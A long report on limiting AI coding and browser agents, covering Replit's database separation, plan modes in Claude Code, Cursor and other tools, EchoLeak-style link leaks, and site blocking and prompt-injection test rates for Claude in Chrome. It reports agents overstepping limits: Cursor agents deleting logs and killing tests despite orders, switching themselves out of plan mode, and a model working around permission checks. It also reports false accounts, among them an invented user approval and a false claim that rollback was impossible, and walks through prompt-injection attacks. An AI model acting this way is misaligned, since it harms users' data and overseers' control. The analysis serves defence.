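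2. The user selects Publish. Replit finds a phone column in production that development lacks, and writes a command to drop it.
3. Replit flags the command as a change that could remove data.
4. Replit tries the migration on a temporary copy of the production database. The user can then open a preview of the new app running on this copy.
5. The user approves, Replit runs the command on the production database, and 5,000 real numbers disappear.

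Of these safeguards, only the warning in step 3 concerns the loss itself. It should stop any user who reads it and knows that the shop needs the numbers. It helps less with harmful changes that remove nothing. Publishing also copies row-level security policies to production, which determine which rows each database account may see. If the agent loosened one of these policies in development, the migration could expose customers' records in production without removing any.

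The test on the copy catches commands that fail. If the agent had instead required every phone number to be unique, and two real customers shared a number, the copy would reveal a conflict that the ten invented customers could not. Dropping a column, however, succeeds on the copy, so the test doesn't catch it. The optional preview might still catch the mistake if the agent forgot to update a page that displays phone numbers, perhaps the one couriers use, and that page breaks. If the agent has updated every such page, the preview will run without errors.

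The remaining safeguard is the user's approval, which only catches problems the user understands by then. A user who asked for a shorter form may think the dropped column is what they requested. Renaming is even easier to get wrong. When a column called "phone" becomes "mobile", the comparison may show one column removed and another added, so Replit asks the user whether this is a rename. Replit warns that if the user doesn't confirm it, "the data is dropped".

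Users' posts show the approval step both working and confusing people. In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user trying to publish found that the migration would drop a column from each of three tables. The columns prevented duplicate transactions, and according to the user they still existed in development, so the comparison seems to have been wrong. The user noticed in time and didn't approve the migration, but had then been waiting nine days for Replit's support team.

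Another user, in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, had 84 tables in development and 71 in production and planned to handle the difference with a separate script. The user had set an option to ignore Replit's migrations, but Replit still showed its list of conflicts. The user had to ask the forum and Replit's support team whether clicking Submit would change the production database or do nothing, and approval from someone that unsure is a very weak safeguard.

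If the user approves deleting the phone numbers and regrets it, they can restore the production database to an earlier point in its history. Replit keeps seven days of history by default, although the owner can shorten this or turn it off, and some paid plans allow 28 days. A restore replaces the whole database, so if the shop restores it on the third day to recover the numbers, it also loses three days of orders and can't restore forward to get them back. Where a read-only view of the earlier data is available, the user can copy the numbers from there and keep the new orders. After the history runs out, the numbers can be recovered only from a separate backup.

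Replit's comparison can also fail altogether. In *Failed to check for database diff*, a user could no longer publish because the comparison kept crashing. Blocking publication is the safe way to fail, since it keeps unchecked migrations from reaching live data. But the user suspected that the number of tables was causing the crash and tried to get past the safeguard, much as an agent might, by manually cutting the production database from 993 tables to 630. This didn't help, and the user put most of the tables back.

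### Live data without a structural change

The comparison at publication checks the database's structure but not what the app's code will do to its rows. This is a broader risk than the dropped column. The published app must be able to change live data to take orders, and the agent writes the app's code. Suppose the agent adds a line that deletes old test customers whenever the app starts. In development, the line deletes a few made-up records. After publication, the same line runs with the production value of DATABASE_URL and deletes the record of every real customer who matches its criteria for a test customer.

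A line that deletes rows changes no columns or tables, so the comparison would not flag it. Replit also runs a security scan during publishing, but the scan may not flag the line either, because many programs delete rows as part of their normal operation. The preview could reveal the damage if the line runs there and the user checks the number of customers. Otherwise, the user may first learn of the deletion from a complaint.

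The user with 84 tables ran a script that applied structural changes to the production database whenever the published app started. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, another user recommended asking the agent to write a script that pushes development data into production, and reported that this worked. The agent would have been doing what the user wanted, but such a script could also overwrite live data by mistake.

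An app may also have credentials for other databases. Users keep passwords and tokens in a part of Replit called Secrets, and Replit says the agent can check what is there. The read replica doesn't protect customer data that an app stores with Supabase or another outside provider, because Replit's restriction covers only the databases it manages. The agent could presumably use the outside credential with whatever permissions it carries. PocketOS lost its data in a similar way, when an agent working in staging found a token that also worked on production.

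A user can also recreate the problem on Replit's own databases. The production database's settings display its full address and password, which Replit warns users not to paste into a chat. A user who pastes them into the agent's chat gives the agent a way around the replica. Replit also notes that a DATABASE_URL the user has added to Secrets can override the one Replit supplies.

Some users deliberately undo the separation between development and live databases. One user who started a thread about keeping the databases in sync understood the reasons for separating them but found it "a little annoying" during active development, and asked for the old arrangement back. One reply suggested pointing the published app at the development database, which would give the agent full control of live data again. Separation is inconvenient for people who build quickly and alone, since test data no longer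 appears in the live app and live corrections no longer appear in the test one. When users have reasons to undo a restriction, there needs to be some way to detect that they have done so.

### The shutdown of shared legacy databases

Until December 2025, Replit hosted development databases with Neon, an outside company. When someone forked an app under that system (copied it to start a new one, which Replit also calls remixing), the copy kept the original's DATABASE_URL, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. An agent working on the copy could have wiped the original's live data, and the person instructing it might not have known that the two apps were connected. One forum user who learned this in the thread on remixing wrote that they had "almost wrecked a perfectly good app".

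Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after it released the separation. The shutdown affected published apps that had been forked or remixed from another app and still used the legacy Neon database Replit had created for the original. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* lists two signs for owners to look for: database connection errors in the published app after Replit's move from Neon to its own system, and a source app that had a database before 9 January 2026.

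By this description, the shutdown did not cover an old app that wasn't a copy of another, even if its development and production versions shared a database. The wider move to Replit's own system may have fixed many of these apps. But Replit still tells users how to recognise an app whose development and production connections lead to the same database, so it evidently expects that some remain.

Closing this route also put data at risk. Replit warned owners that they might lose data permanently if they did nothing. An owner whose data was only in the shared database had to export it, delete the old credential, import the data into the app's own development database and publish again with a new production database. The last step overwrites anything already in production. To an owner who had chosen Replit because they had never managed a database, these steps could seem about as dangerous as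 the agent.

### Later reports of damage

A frustrated user's post, *Go back to unified Database*, gives direct evidence that the restriction works. The user, ericgurr, had remixed an old app and wanted the agent to correct some live records, but the agent could "only modify dev". It recommended removing the development database, which another user warned against, and ericgurr decided to make the corrections by hand with database commands. The restriction stopped the agent from changing the live records, but its advice could have caused a different loss, and a person could now mistype a command instead of the agent.

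Other users report that data did go missing after the separation. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user says that Replit connected the live app to the wrong production database, and that finding the right one took eight hours. The agent had repeatedly stated that development and production shared a database, even though the project's notes described the two in detail. The app departed from Replit's standard setup by reading its production database address from a variable with a different name. The customers' data disappeared from the live app without any rows being deleted, because the code was reading from a different database.

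The most worrying report is among the least detailed. *Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE* (contact1576, 2026), posted on 2 April 2026, reported that an app had been down for more than ten hours. The ALTER ROLE command can change a database account, including its password. The poster has since deleted the text, leaving only the title. If the title is accurate, the agent had a connection that could change a database the app depended on, and a read replica would have rejected the command. The database may have been a legacy one, since Replit had not yet closed the shared ones, but the title alone can't confirm this.

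The cause is even less clear in two other threads. In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent reported that a migration had emptied all the user's tables, but it is unclear whether the app was live. In *Lost of database records*, a user lost every record in the project's only database and then found that the restore function returned an error. A second user in that thread reported losing "my entire production data". Neither user said that the agent had caused the loss.

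None of these accounts establishes that the agent wrote to a separate production database through the connection Replit gives it, which is the only thing the separation prevents. The restriction may be working, or failures may have gone unrecognised. Lemkin had a large audience and an agent that described what it had done, but a shop owner who finds rows missing may not know whether the cause was the agent, the published code, a migration or their own last click, and may never post about it. The forum also doesn't show how many apps lost data before the separation, so it can't show whether the rate has fallen. A report would need to include the command and the database account that ran it to be evidence that the separation failed.

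## Planning and chat-only modes, and what text can still do

Separate databases kept Replit's agent away from live data, but the agent could still change the rest of a project. An operator can narrow permissions further, so that the agent can read and talk but not change anything. Many coding agents have a plan mode close to this, in which the agent studies the project and proposes changes, and the user decides whether it may start. Some products use software to block any change the agent attempts, while others rely on a prompt telling the model not to make changes, which agents have ignored. Even when the restriction holds, the agent can still produce text that misleads a person or carries private data to an outsider.

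### What Replit and Claude Code allow while planning

Lemkin's code freeze failed because it was only a set of instructions. Within days, Masad promised a "planning/chat-only mode so you can strategize without risking your codebase", as Sawers reported in *From vibe coding to vibe planning* (2025). Replit released Plan mode on 5 September 2025.

The user turns on Replit's Plan mode with a toggle beside the chat box. According to Replit's page *Plan mode*, the agent can then answer questions, discuss the design and draft an ordered task list without modifying the project's code or data. The user can revise the list, cancel it, or approve it so the agent starts building. If the agent builds in the background, its changes wait for the user's review unless the user has chosen to apply them automatically. Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes planning as read-only, but neither page explains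 whether Replit's software would block a change the model tried to make.

Replit's users had wanted a mode like this for reasons mostly unrelated to lost databases. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, quotes one who would ask how something might be done, only for the agent to "fly off to develop it without discussion or answers". Another had found that asking for the plan as a text file almost always kept the agent from doing anything else.

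Anthropic added a plan mode to Claude Code in June 2025. In the current version, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude reads files, explores the project with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and writes a plan. The program blocks edits until the user approves the plan. By default, the second model that Anthropic built for auto mode reviews the shell commands. If auto mode is off or unavailable, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set.

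However, plan mode doesn't block edits in Claude Code terminal sessions started with "bypass permissions" available, a setting that lets the agent act with almost no checks. Nearly all commands in those sessions also run unreviewed. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed, so this exception affects many people, and they have the fewest other safeguards.

Approving a plan also switches the session to whichever mode the user picks at the approval prompt, which can be manual approval of each edit, auto mode, or, if the user started with bypass on, no further prompts at all. Users can easily approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally leaves plan mode, approves the plan while the approval prompt is open. Still, people do seem to read plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single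 action. Perhaps plans are easier to judge than isolated commands, or perhaps they are more often wrong.

### Asking the model or refusing the call

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Ronacher (2025) reported that the agent still had its editing tools in plan mode when he examined Claude Code in December 2025. He had expected the tools to be read-only, but the agent apparently used one of the editing tools to write its plan. Plan mode added repeated reminders to the prompt not to edit anything except the plan file, and he found no other enforcement. In *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, eyesofish came to the same conclusion from the source code.

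Anthropic's current documentation describes a firmer block than this, so the company may have tightened the mode since. But Ronacher also writes that he usually runs Claude Code with every permission granted, so he may have seen the exception that still exists.

Telling the model what it may do often works. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code stopped overreaching when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. A prompt also suits planning, where the agent has to write one file and leave the others alone. That is hard to arrange if the only choice is to keep or remove a general editing tool.

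AgentScope's *Plan Mode*, from the documentation of a framework for building agents, shows how software can enforce a planning mode. While the agent is planning, the program allows only read-only tools and four others, which enter the mode, write the plan, leave the mode and keep a to-do list. It rejects every other call and tells the model why. The plan has its own writing tool because a general one would let the model write anywhere. The agent can ask to leave the mode, but a person has to confirm.

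Windsurf, another coding tool, has both kinds of mode. Its *Cascade Modes* lists Plan with all tools enabled and Ask with search tools only. After an incident, only Ask would take tools away from the agent, though "Plan" sounds just as cautious.

Removing tools can cause problems if the model isn't told. In *Agent doesn’t know it lacks Edit access*, a Cursor user complained in July 2025 that after a switch to Cursor's Ask mode, the model still tried to edit files and often failed to answer the question. A program that refuses the call and explains why, as AgentScope's does, should reduce this problem. A planning mode can also block lookups that a good plan needs. Salesforce's coding agent used to get a "Blocked in Plan Mode" notice when it tried to look up how a customer's system was set up. Salesforce's *Agentforce Vibes 4.3.0* (2026) allowed those lookups but still blocked writes.

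### Changes made in Cursor's plan mode

PocketOS's agent was running in Cursor, and other Cursor users have reported agents that acted while they were supposed to be planning. *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a forum post from December 2025, describes the worst damage. The user had asked why a dashboard still showed two finished test runs as in progress. The agent deleted about 70 log files on each of two remote machines, killed running tests, and carried on after the user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". According to the user, most of this happened in plan mode.

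The timeline comes from a report that the user told the agent to write, so it is weak evidence of the agent's motives. A Cursor employee asked for confirmation that plan mode had been on, but treated the case as a critical bug in how Cursor enforced the mode. The user recovered the files on one machine from the project's version history. The other machine may have lost the results of the interrupted tests.

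Cursor had instructed the agent in its prompt not to make edits or run anything that wasn't read-only. If the user is right about the mode, the software let the commands through anyway. Cursor's replies to other users also suggest that the restriction depended heavily on the prompt. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, from early 2026, a user asked for a change to the plan and the agent changed the code. An employee explained that in long threads the model was "more likely to lose the planning mode constraint", and suggested starting a new chat or rewording the request. The user tried both without success. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, staff advised switching away from Gemini 3 Pro because plan mode was more stable with other models. If software had been blocking the edits, neither the length of the chat nor the choice of model should have mattered.

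The same employee recommended Ask mode for anyone who wanted to view files without risking changes. Cursor lists Ask as read-only, while Plan can edit once the user approves. Pineiro's *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode* reported another unwanted edit in March 2026, and staff later replied that an update had fixed the problem.

An agent can also get out of plan mode by changing the mode. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user reported that Cursor had begun carrying out a half-finished plan unprompted, deleting files and creating almost 50 unwanted ones. A report from April 2026, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, describes a similar switch in detail:

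1. The agent asked what the plan should cover, and the user answered.
2. The agent took the answer as approval and called a tool to switch itself into Agent mode, where it could edit files.
3. The tool returned a message that the user had rejected the switch.
4. Cursor then told the agent that it was in Agent mode and should continue.

The user stepped in before the agent changed any files. A Cursor employee thought the rejection and the mode change had probably happened out of order, which is an ordinary software fault. The model's mistake was to treat an answer as permission. A working approval step would have contained that mistake, but Cursor's failed. According to the user, Cursor's prompt also told the agent to be proactive about switching modes, which probably made the mistake more likely.

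A user reported a problem like Cursor's in *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, complaining that OpenAI's coding agent was editing files in a mode meant for talking and planning.

### Shell commands, helper agents and connected services

An agent with a shell can often still change files even when software blocks its editing tools. AgentScope blocks the shell by default during planning because its program checks only the tool's name, and the same shell tool can list a folder or delete it. Developers who want the agent to investigate more freely can turn the shell back on, but then only the prompt keeps the agent from making changes. xAI's *Plan Mode* has the same gap. Its coding agent may edit only the plan file, even if the user has chosen to approve everything, but a shell command can still write to other files by redirecting its output into them. The damage in the December Cursor case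 came largely from shell commands, so removing the editing tools would not have prevented it.

Other developers have the program check each command. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* allows only read-only shell commands, such as listing files or viewing a project's history, and read-only database queries. This keeps the agent more useful, but the program has to classify every command correctly.

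Some agents can start helper agents to do part of the work. In AgentScope, helpers don't automatically inherit the read-only restriction, and its documentation lists this as a known gap. The parent's block on edits doesn't apply to xAI's helpers either, although the user's general permission settings still do. Salesforce avoids the problem by not letting the agent start helpers while it plans.

Connected services can also undo the restriction. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a mode that removes file editing and the terminal but keeps every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. An agent in this mode can still delete a database if one of those tools allows it.

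Claude Code users can set a firmer limit than plan mode by adding "deny" rules, which apply in every mode, including bypass. According to Anthropic, the program enforces these rules, and nothing in a prompt changes what they allow. A rule that names a whole tool takes it away from the model, while a rule for one kind of command, such as the usual command for deleting files, blocks only the calls that match. The agent could still delete a file with a different command, so after a deletion it is safer to deny the whole shell until someone knows what the agent needs.

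### Advice that a person carries out

Even if all of these gaps are closed and the agent can only talk, its advice can still cause harm. In March 2026, Meta had a serious security incident because an agent gave an employee inaccurate advice. For almost two hours, staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* adds that the agent reportedly posted the advice on an internal forum without approval. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the news coverage, says Meta rated the incident "Sev 1".

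A chat-only mode would have stopped the agent from posting but would not have corrected its advice. An employee who got the same answer in a private chat could have caused the same exposure. Something similar happened at Amazon, where an agent gave bad advice drawn from an outdated wiki.

In one respect, advice is more dangerous than a tool call. A command that an agent writes for a person to run bypasses any check on the agent's own calls and runs with the person's permissions, which are usually wider than the agent's. Suppose a shop owner asks a chat-only assistant how to free up storage, and it gives them a command to delete a volume that it wrongly believes is empty. If they paste the command into a terminal where they are logged in as the account's owner, restricting the assistant to chat won't prevent the deletion.

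The best place for protection is therefore the service itself. An undo period and a rule that a second person must approve changes to who can see data both work whether a person or an agent makes the change. The person can also run the suggested command from a limited account or try it on a copy. Asking the assistant what the command would do if its assumption were wrong also helps, though the answer comes from the same assistant and may also be wrong.

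### False reports about what happened

The Replit agent falsely said that a rollback was impossible, which it could have done without permission to act. A user who believes such a report may give up on a recovery that would have worked, or start a repair that makes things worse.

An agent can also be wrong about what the user said. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a Cursor user reported that the agent had started building without approval and then falsely claimed that the user had written an instruction to implement the plan. Cursor staff confirmed that the mode was skipping approval and called the invented message especially concerning. If a program lets the agent act based on a model's judgment of whether the user agreed, an invented message could pass as consent. A button that only the user can press avoids this, provided the program checks the button and not the model's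 account of it.

False reports are a good reason to leave a chat-only assistant some read-only tools. An assistant that can't check whether a backup exists is likely to guess, and it will state the guess as confidently as a fact. If it can read the list of backups, the program can show the user that list directly, next to the model's description.

### Private data in links and images

Text can also send information out of a company, because a web address can contain data. When a browser requests an address, the server receives all of it, including any words added to the end. An assistant that writes an address into its reply can therefore pass on whatever it has read.

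EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, could have let an attacker steal private information through Copilot's replies. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and put private information into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser would then load the image without a click, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

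Taking away Copilot's ability to send email would not have stopped this, because the reply itself could leak the data. A repair has to change how the program displays the reply, for example by refusing to load images from unknown sites or by showing links as plain text so that the user sees where they lead. Anthropic made a small change of this sort to Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor on 6 November 2026. Links in Claude's replies that point to Claude's own sign-in, connector or API addresses now appear as text and no longer open in the browser. The change covers only those addresses and does not prevent leaks through images.

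Read-only tools can leak data in the same way. Continue's plan mode lets the agent fetch web pages, and requesting a page sends out an address, just as loading an image does. An agent that has read a customer list and a stranger's instructions could put one customer's details into each address it fetches. The mode would still be working as described, because the agent would have changed nothing. An operator worried about prompt injection should treat fetching a page as a way of sending data, and limit it to approved sites or remove it.

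Sometimes users publish the text themselves. Meta stopped a sharing feature in its Muse assistant in October 2026 after researchers found thousands of shared chats in public internet records. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reported that the chats included data on employees' absences and a job candidate's confidential preparation. Withdrawing the feature narrowed what Muse could do but kept the chat available. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts from a month later raising the concern that Muse could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If that were happening, removing the sharing feature would not help, and Meta would need to withdraw the chat itself.

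### What else a chat-only assistant should lose

Most plan modes restrict writing but barely restrict reading, and the PocketOS incident began when the agent read a token in an unrelated file. An agent that finds a token while planning may not be able to use it yet, but it can still include the token in its reply or the plan, where it may end up in a shared chat. Once the user approves the plan, the agent can use whatever it has found. Before relying on a planning mode, the operator should therefore move passwords and tokens out of files the assistant can read, or block access to those files.

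Outside content should not load automatically, either in what the assistant reads or in what it displays. A planted instruction that gets into a plan is a particular problem because the user may approve it with the rest. In a long plan, a step that sends a file to a "backup" address could easily look routine.

The assistant must also be unable to restore its own powers. Windsurf lets its agent switch automatically to Code mode when it detects that the user is ready, which is normally convenient but wrong after an incident. Cursor has a setting that turns automatic switching off, which staff recommended as a temporary measure after the April report. The April case is also a reason not to rely on that setting alone. If the operator gives the session a read-only credential, the database will reject the agent's changes even if the agent gets back into its acting mode. Replit's read replica protects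 live data in the same way, whichever mode the agent is in.

### Why keep the conversation going

Under these limits, the assistant can still help after an incident. It can search logs for the command that did the damage, compare a backup with the current data, and explain an error message to an owner who has never managed a database. Snowflake's read-only queries would let an agent count the missing rows but not change the remaining ones. The assistant could also help with slow work like Crane's reconstruction of the lost bookings, matching the records while a person enters the results.

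The agent can also keep reviewing code and drafting changes for a person to apply. A complete shutdown would push some users towards a general chatbot that can't access their logs or documentation. Its advice would rest on less information, and the operator would have no record of it.

A user who asks the agent for help with recovery is taking advice from the agent that caused the loss. The mistaken belief behind the damage may still be in the conversation, and the model may build on it. Starting a new chat removes that history, but the user should first save the old one as evidence. The user should also insist on seeing the log entry or documentation page behind any claim that data is safe or gone, and should hold off on any repair that deletes something, since both deletions at Railway began as repairs.

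## Blocking categories of websites in browser agents

A browser agent opens pages, clicks and types in a web browser, often one where the user is already logged in to email, shops and a bank. It would be of little use in a chat-only mode, so its maker may instead restrict which sites it can visit. Blocking banks, for example, keeps the agent away from sites where one mistake could be expensive. However, the block doesn't protect the sites that stay open, and a prompt injection can both reach the agent and do all its damage on one of those.

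### Checking the address first

The main example here is Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser, now called Claude in Chrome. In *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, sshh12 (2026) read the extension's source code and found that it looks up a site's category before Claude opens a page on it.

1. Claude reads the shop's order page, which says that the shop has issued the refund. It then proposes to open the website of the user's bank.
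2. The extension sends the bank's domain (its name on the web, such as example.com) to an Anthropic server, which returns a category.
3. The extension applies the rule for that category. It opens an unrestricted site if the user's permissions allow it, and replaces a fully blocked site with a notice. For some sites it asks the user every time and never offers to remember the answer. A separate category covers sites that the user's employer has blocked.
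4. If the extension blocks the bank or the user refuses, Claude doesn't get the page. It can still report what the shop's page said and suggest that the user check the account themselves.

Because the categories are on a server, Anthropic can presumably block a newly discovered dangerous site for everyone without releasing a new version of the extension. In the version sshh12 read, the extension kept each answer from the server for only five minutes. Before a click or keystroke, it also checked whether the tab's domain had changed since Claude last looked at the page.

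The lookup is coarse because it classifies whole domains. A webmail service or forum usually shows text from many strangers on a single domain, so the extension has to allow all of that text or none of it.

Users can also control access to individual sites. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user can approve one action or give a site standing approval, which they can later revoke in the settings. In manual mode in the extension's older side panel, Claude first lists the sites it plans to use for a task and must ask before visiting any others. This should expose an injection that tries to send the agent to an unlisted site.

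The newer panel doesn't start with such a list. By default, a second model reviews each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode, and the user sees fewer requests. Revoking a site's standing approval may not keep Claude off it, since the second model could still classify a visit as safe. A user who wants to keep Claude off a site after an incident should at least switch to manual approval.

### From a block to a question

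Anthropic announced the Claude for Chrome extension in August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers. The company had blocked high-risk categories of sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated content, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Its current help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, lists only adult sites and known piracy sites as blocked. Claude now asks for permission before opening a financial site.

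This change lets Claude do useful tasks such as looking up a payment, but safety on those sites now depends partly on whether the user approves the visit. Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts and prohibits Claude from trading investments. Those rules don't prevent Claude from exposing private information, because it takes screenshots to see a page and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. A user who approves a visit to look up one payment may also show Claude the account balance and a month of other transactions.

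In one of the help page's examples of an attack, a harmless-looking to-do list contains invisible text telling Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in the document. If the extension blocks the bank's website, Claude can't fetch the statements there, even if it doesn't recognise the attack. If the extension instead asks for permission to visit the site, the user has a chance to question why a to-do list requires it. Neither measure protects copies of the statements in the user's email.

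### The email that emptied a mailbox

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude with a malicious email that seemed to come from the user's employer. The email asked Claude to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails while processing the inbox.

Blocking financial, adult and pirated-content sites could not have prevented the deletion, because the attack and the damage both occurred in the mailbox where the user wanted Claude to work. Blocking webmail would have prevented it, but would also have stopped Claude from drafting email replies, one of the uses Anthropic had in mind for the extension. Anthropic instead added other defences, after which Claude recognised the message as probable phishing and ignored it.

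Restricting the action addresses this failure better than restricting the site. Anthropic's permissions guide now prohibits permanent deletions on every site, including deleting emails and emptying the trash. If the rule holds and an agent falls for a similar email, the user can still recover the messages.

Anthropic doesn't say whether software or Claude's training enforces this rule. The same list prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content", which would be hard to enforce with a fixed check. A user may ask Claude to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, and the check would have to distinguish those tasks from instructions a stranger planted. At least part of the list therefore probably depends on the model's judgment.

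A ban on deletion also does not prevent data theft. In an example Anthropic published in November 2025, a supposed business enquiry contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to forward every email with the word "confidential" to an outside address. The agent can do this without leaving the mailbox or deleting anything, so the operator has to restrict sending as well to contain the attack.

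### Missing sites and flaws in the extension

Anthropic says its blocked categories probably miss some sites, and it asks users to report omissions. An organisation can avoid this problem with an allowlist, which names the sites Claude may use and blocks all others. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it later. For organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension is initially off. After an owner turns it on, Claude still can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

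The same lists apply to a browser built into Claude's desktop app. If a person types the address of a blocked site, the page still loads and they can use it, but a banner explains the block and Claude's tools don't work on the page.

An allowlist has to include the sites people use for work, so it would not have stopped the mailbox attack either. It also restricts only web addresses, so a separately connected email tool would presumably keep working.

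Flaws in the extension can weaken other protections. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Koi Security had found a way for any website to send Claude instructions as if the user had written them, because the extension trusted messages from too wide a range of addresses. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* describes a second flaw, which allowed another extension in the same browser to send Claude commands that appeared to come from Anthropic's site. The security firm LayerX reported this flaw to Anthropic in April 2026, and Anthropic released a patch on 6 May.

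With either flaw, an attacker's command could appear to come from the user. A filter that searches web pages for planted instructions might never scan it, and a check meant to compare Claude's actions with the user's request might use the attacker's request instead. A site block checks only the destination, so it should still have protected the listed sites. Other sites would have depended on the remaining defences.

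### What the attack tests measured

Anthropic has published results from several different tests of its browser agent. Only some of the percentages are comparable, so they can't be read as one steep decline.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025, four browser-specific attack types | not named | 35.7% | 0% |
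| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Later help page | Opus 4.8 | not given | under 0.08% |
| 2026, harder attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, harder attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Anthropic ran the first August test on 29 scenarios in an autonomous mode, in which Claude rarely asked for approval. The browser-specific attacks included instructions hidden in invisible form fields and in the title of a tab. In each test, the attacks stayed the same, so the figures from before and after the safeguards were added are comparable. But Anthropic describes the safeguards as a package that included better built-in instructions, site blocks and early filters for suspicious text, so the results don't show how much the site blocks contributed.

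In November 2025, Anthropic ran a test with an automated attacker that combined known effective techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The test measured attack success rates against the model alone, with the original safeguards and with the improved ones. The original safeguards reduced the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 10.7% for the older Sonnet 4. In August, the launch safeguards had cut the rate by more than half. The measured value of a safeguard evidently depends a great deal on the attacks chosen.

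The help page's figure of under 0.08% comes from internal tests that combine "known effective attack techniques". This sounds like the November test, and if it is, the rate fell at least seventeenfold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic doesn't confirm that the tests match. Comparing 0.08% with the 11.2% from August 2025 would be even less meaningful.

Anthropic's later *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired the test it had developed for the pilot because no attack succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra filters. It replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, these succeeded 16.7% of the time. That was about twelve times the rate Anthropic had reported for the same model that month, because the attacks were stronger.

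With the current filters, no attack in the harder test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. The attack success rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%, and Anthropic checked that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

Similarly, the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, says the company's largest recent gains in agent safety were against prompt injection, including in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each scenario were an independent trial, a 2.3% success rate would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

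*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that defences against injections improved further. It also describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks to finish its tasks. This behaviour matters to anyone relying on a restriction, but a test that counts only attackers' successes would miss it.

None of these tests isolates the effect of site blocks. To measure that, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on the same model and change only the blocklist. Blocks seem to account for little of the improvement, because the published list of blocked categories became shorter while attack success rates fell. Better models and filters are a more likely explanation.

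### A small rate over many attempts

A success rate of 0.08% means that one attack in 1,250 works. If *p* is the chance that a single attack succeeds and *n* is the number of attacks, and if the attacks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0008 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that every attack fails is 0.9992^1,000, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one works is about 55%. At August 2025's success rate of 11.2%, an attacker would have needed only six attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

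Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. The success rate against Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface also rose more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Presumably the model resists some kinds of attack almost every time, so repeating them adds little.

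The 55% figure may therefore be too high for one attacker who keeps trying similar tricks on one user, and too low for an attacker who learns from each failure or uses a technique missing from Anthropic's tests. Once an attack works, the attacker can send it to thousands of people who use the same agent. The average number of successes across all users doesn't depend on whether attacks succeed independently of each other. A million attacks with a 0.08% success rate would produce about 800 successes on average, though they might come in a burst after someone finds a weakness.

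A person could open 1,000 ordinary pages with Claude and never encounter an injection. Site restrictions can help without making the model more resistant to attacks. A short allowlist reduces how often the agent reads strangers' text, and blocking valuable sites limits what a successful attack can reach.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Two days before Anthropic's pilot, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, predicted that an agent in a browser extension could not be built safely. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection, and he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

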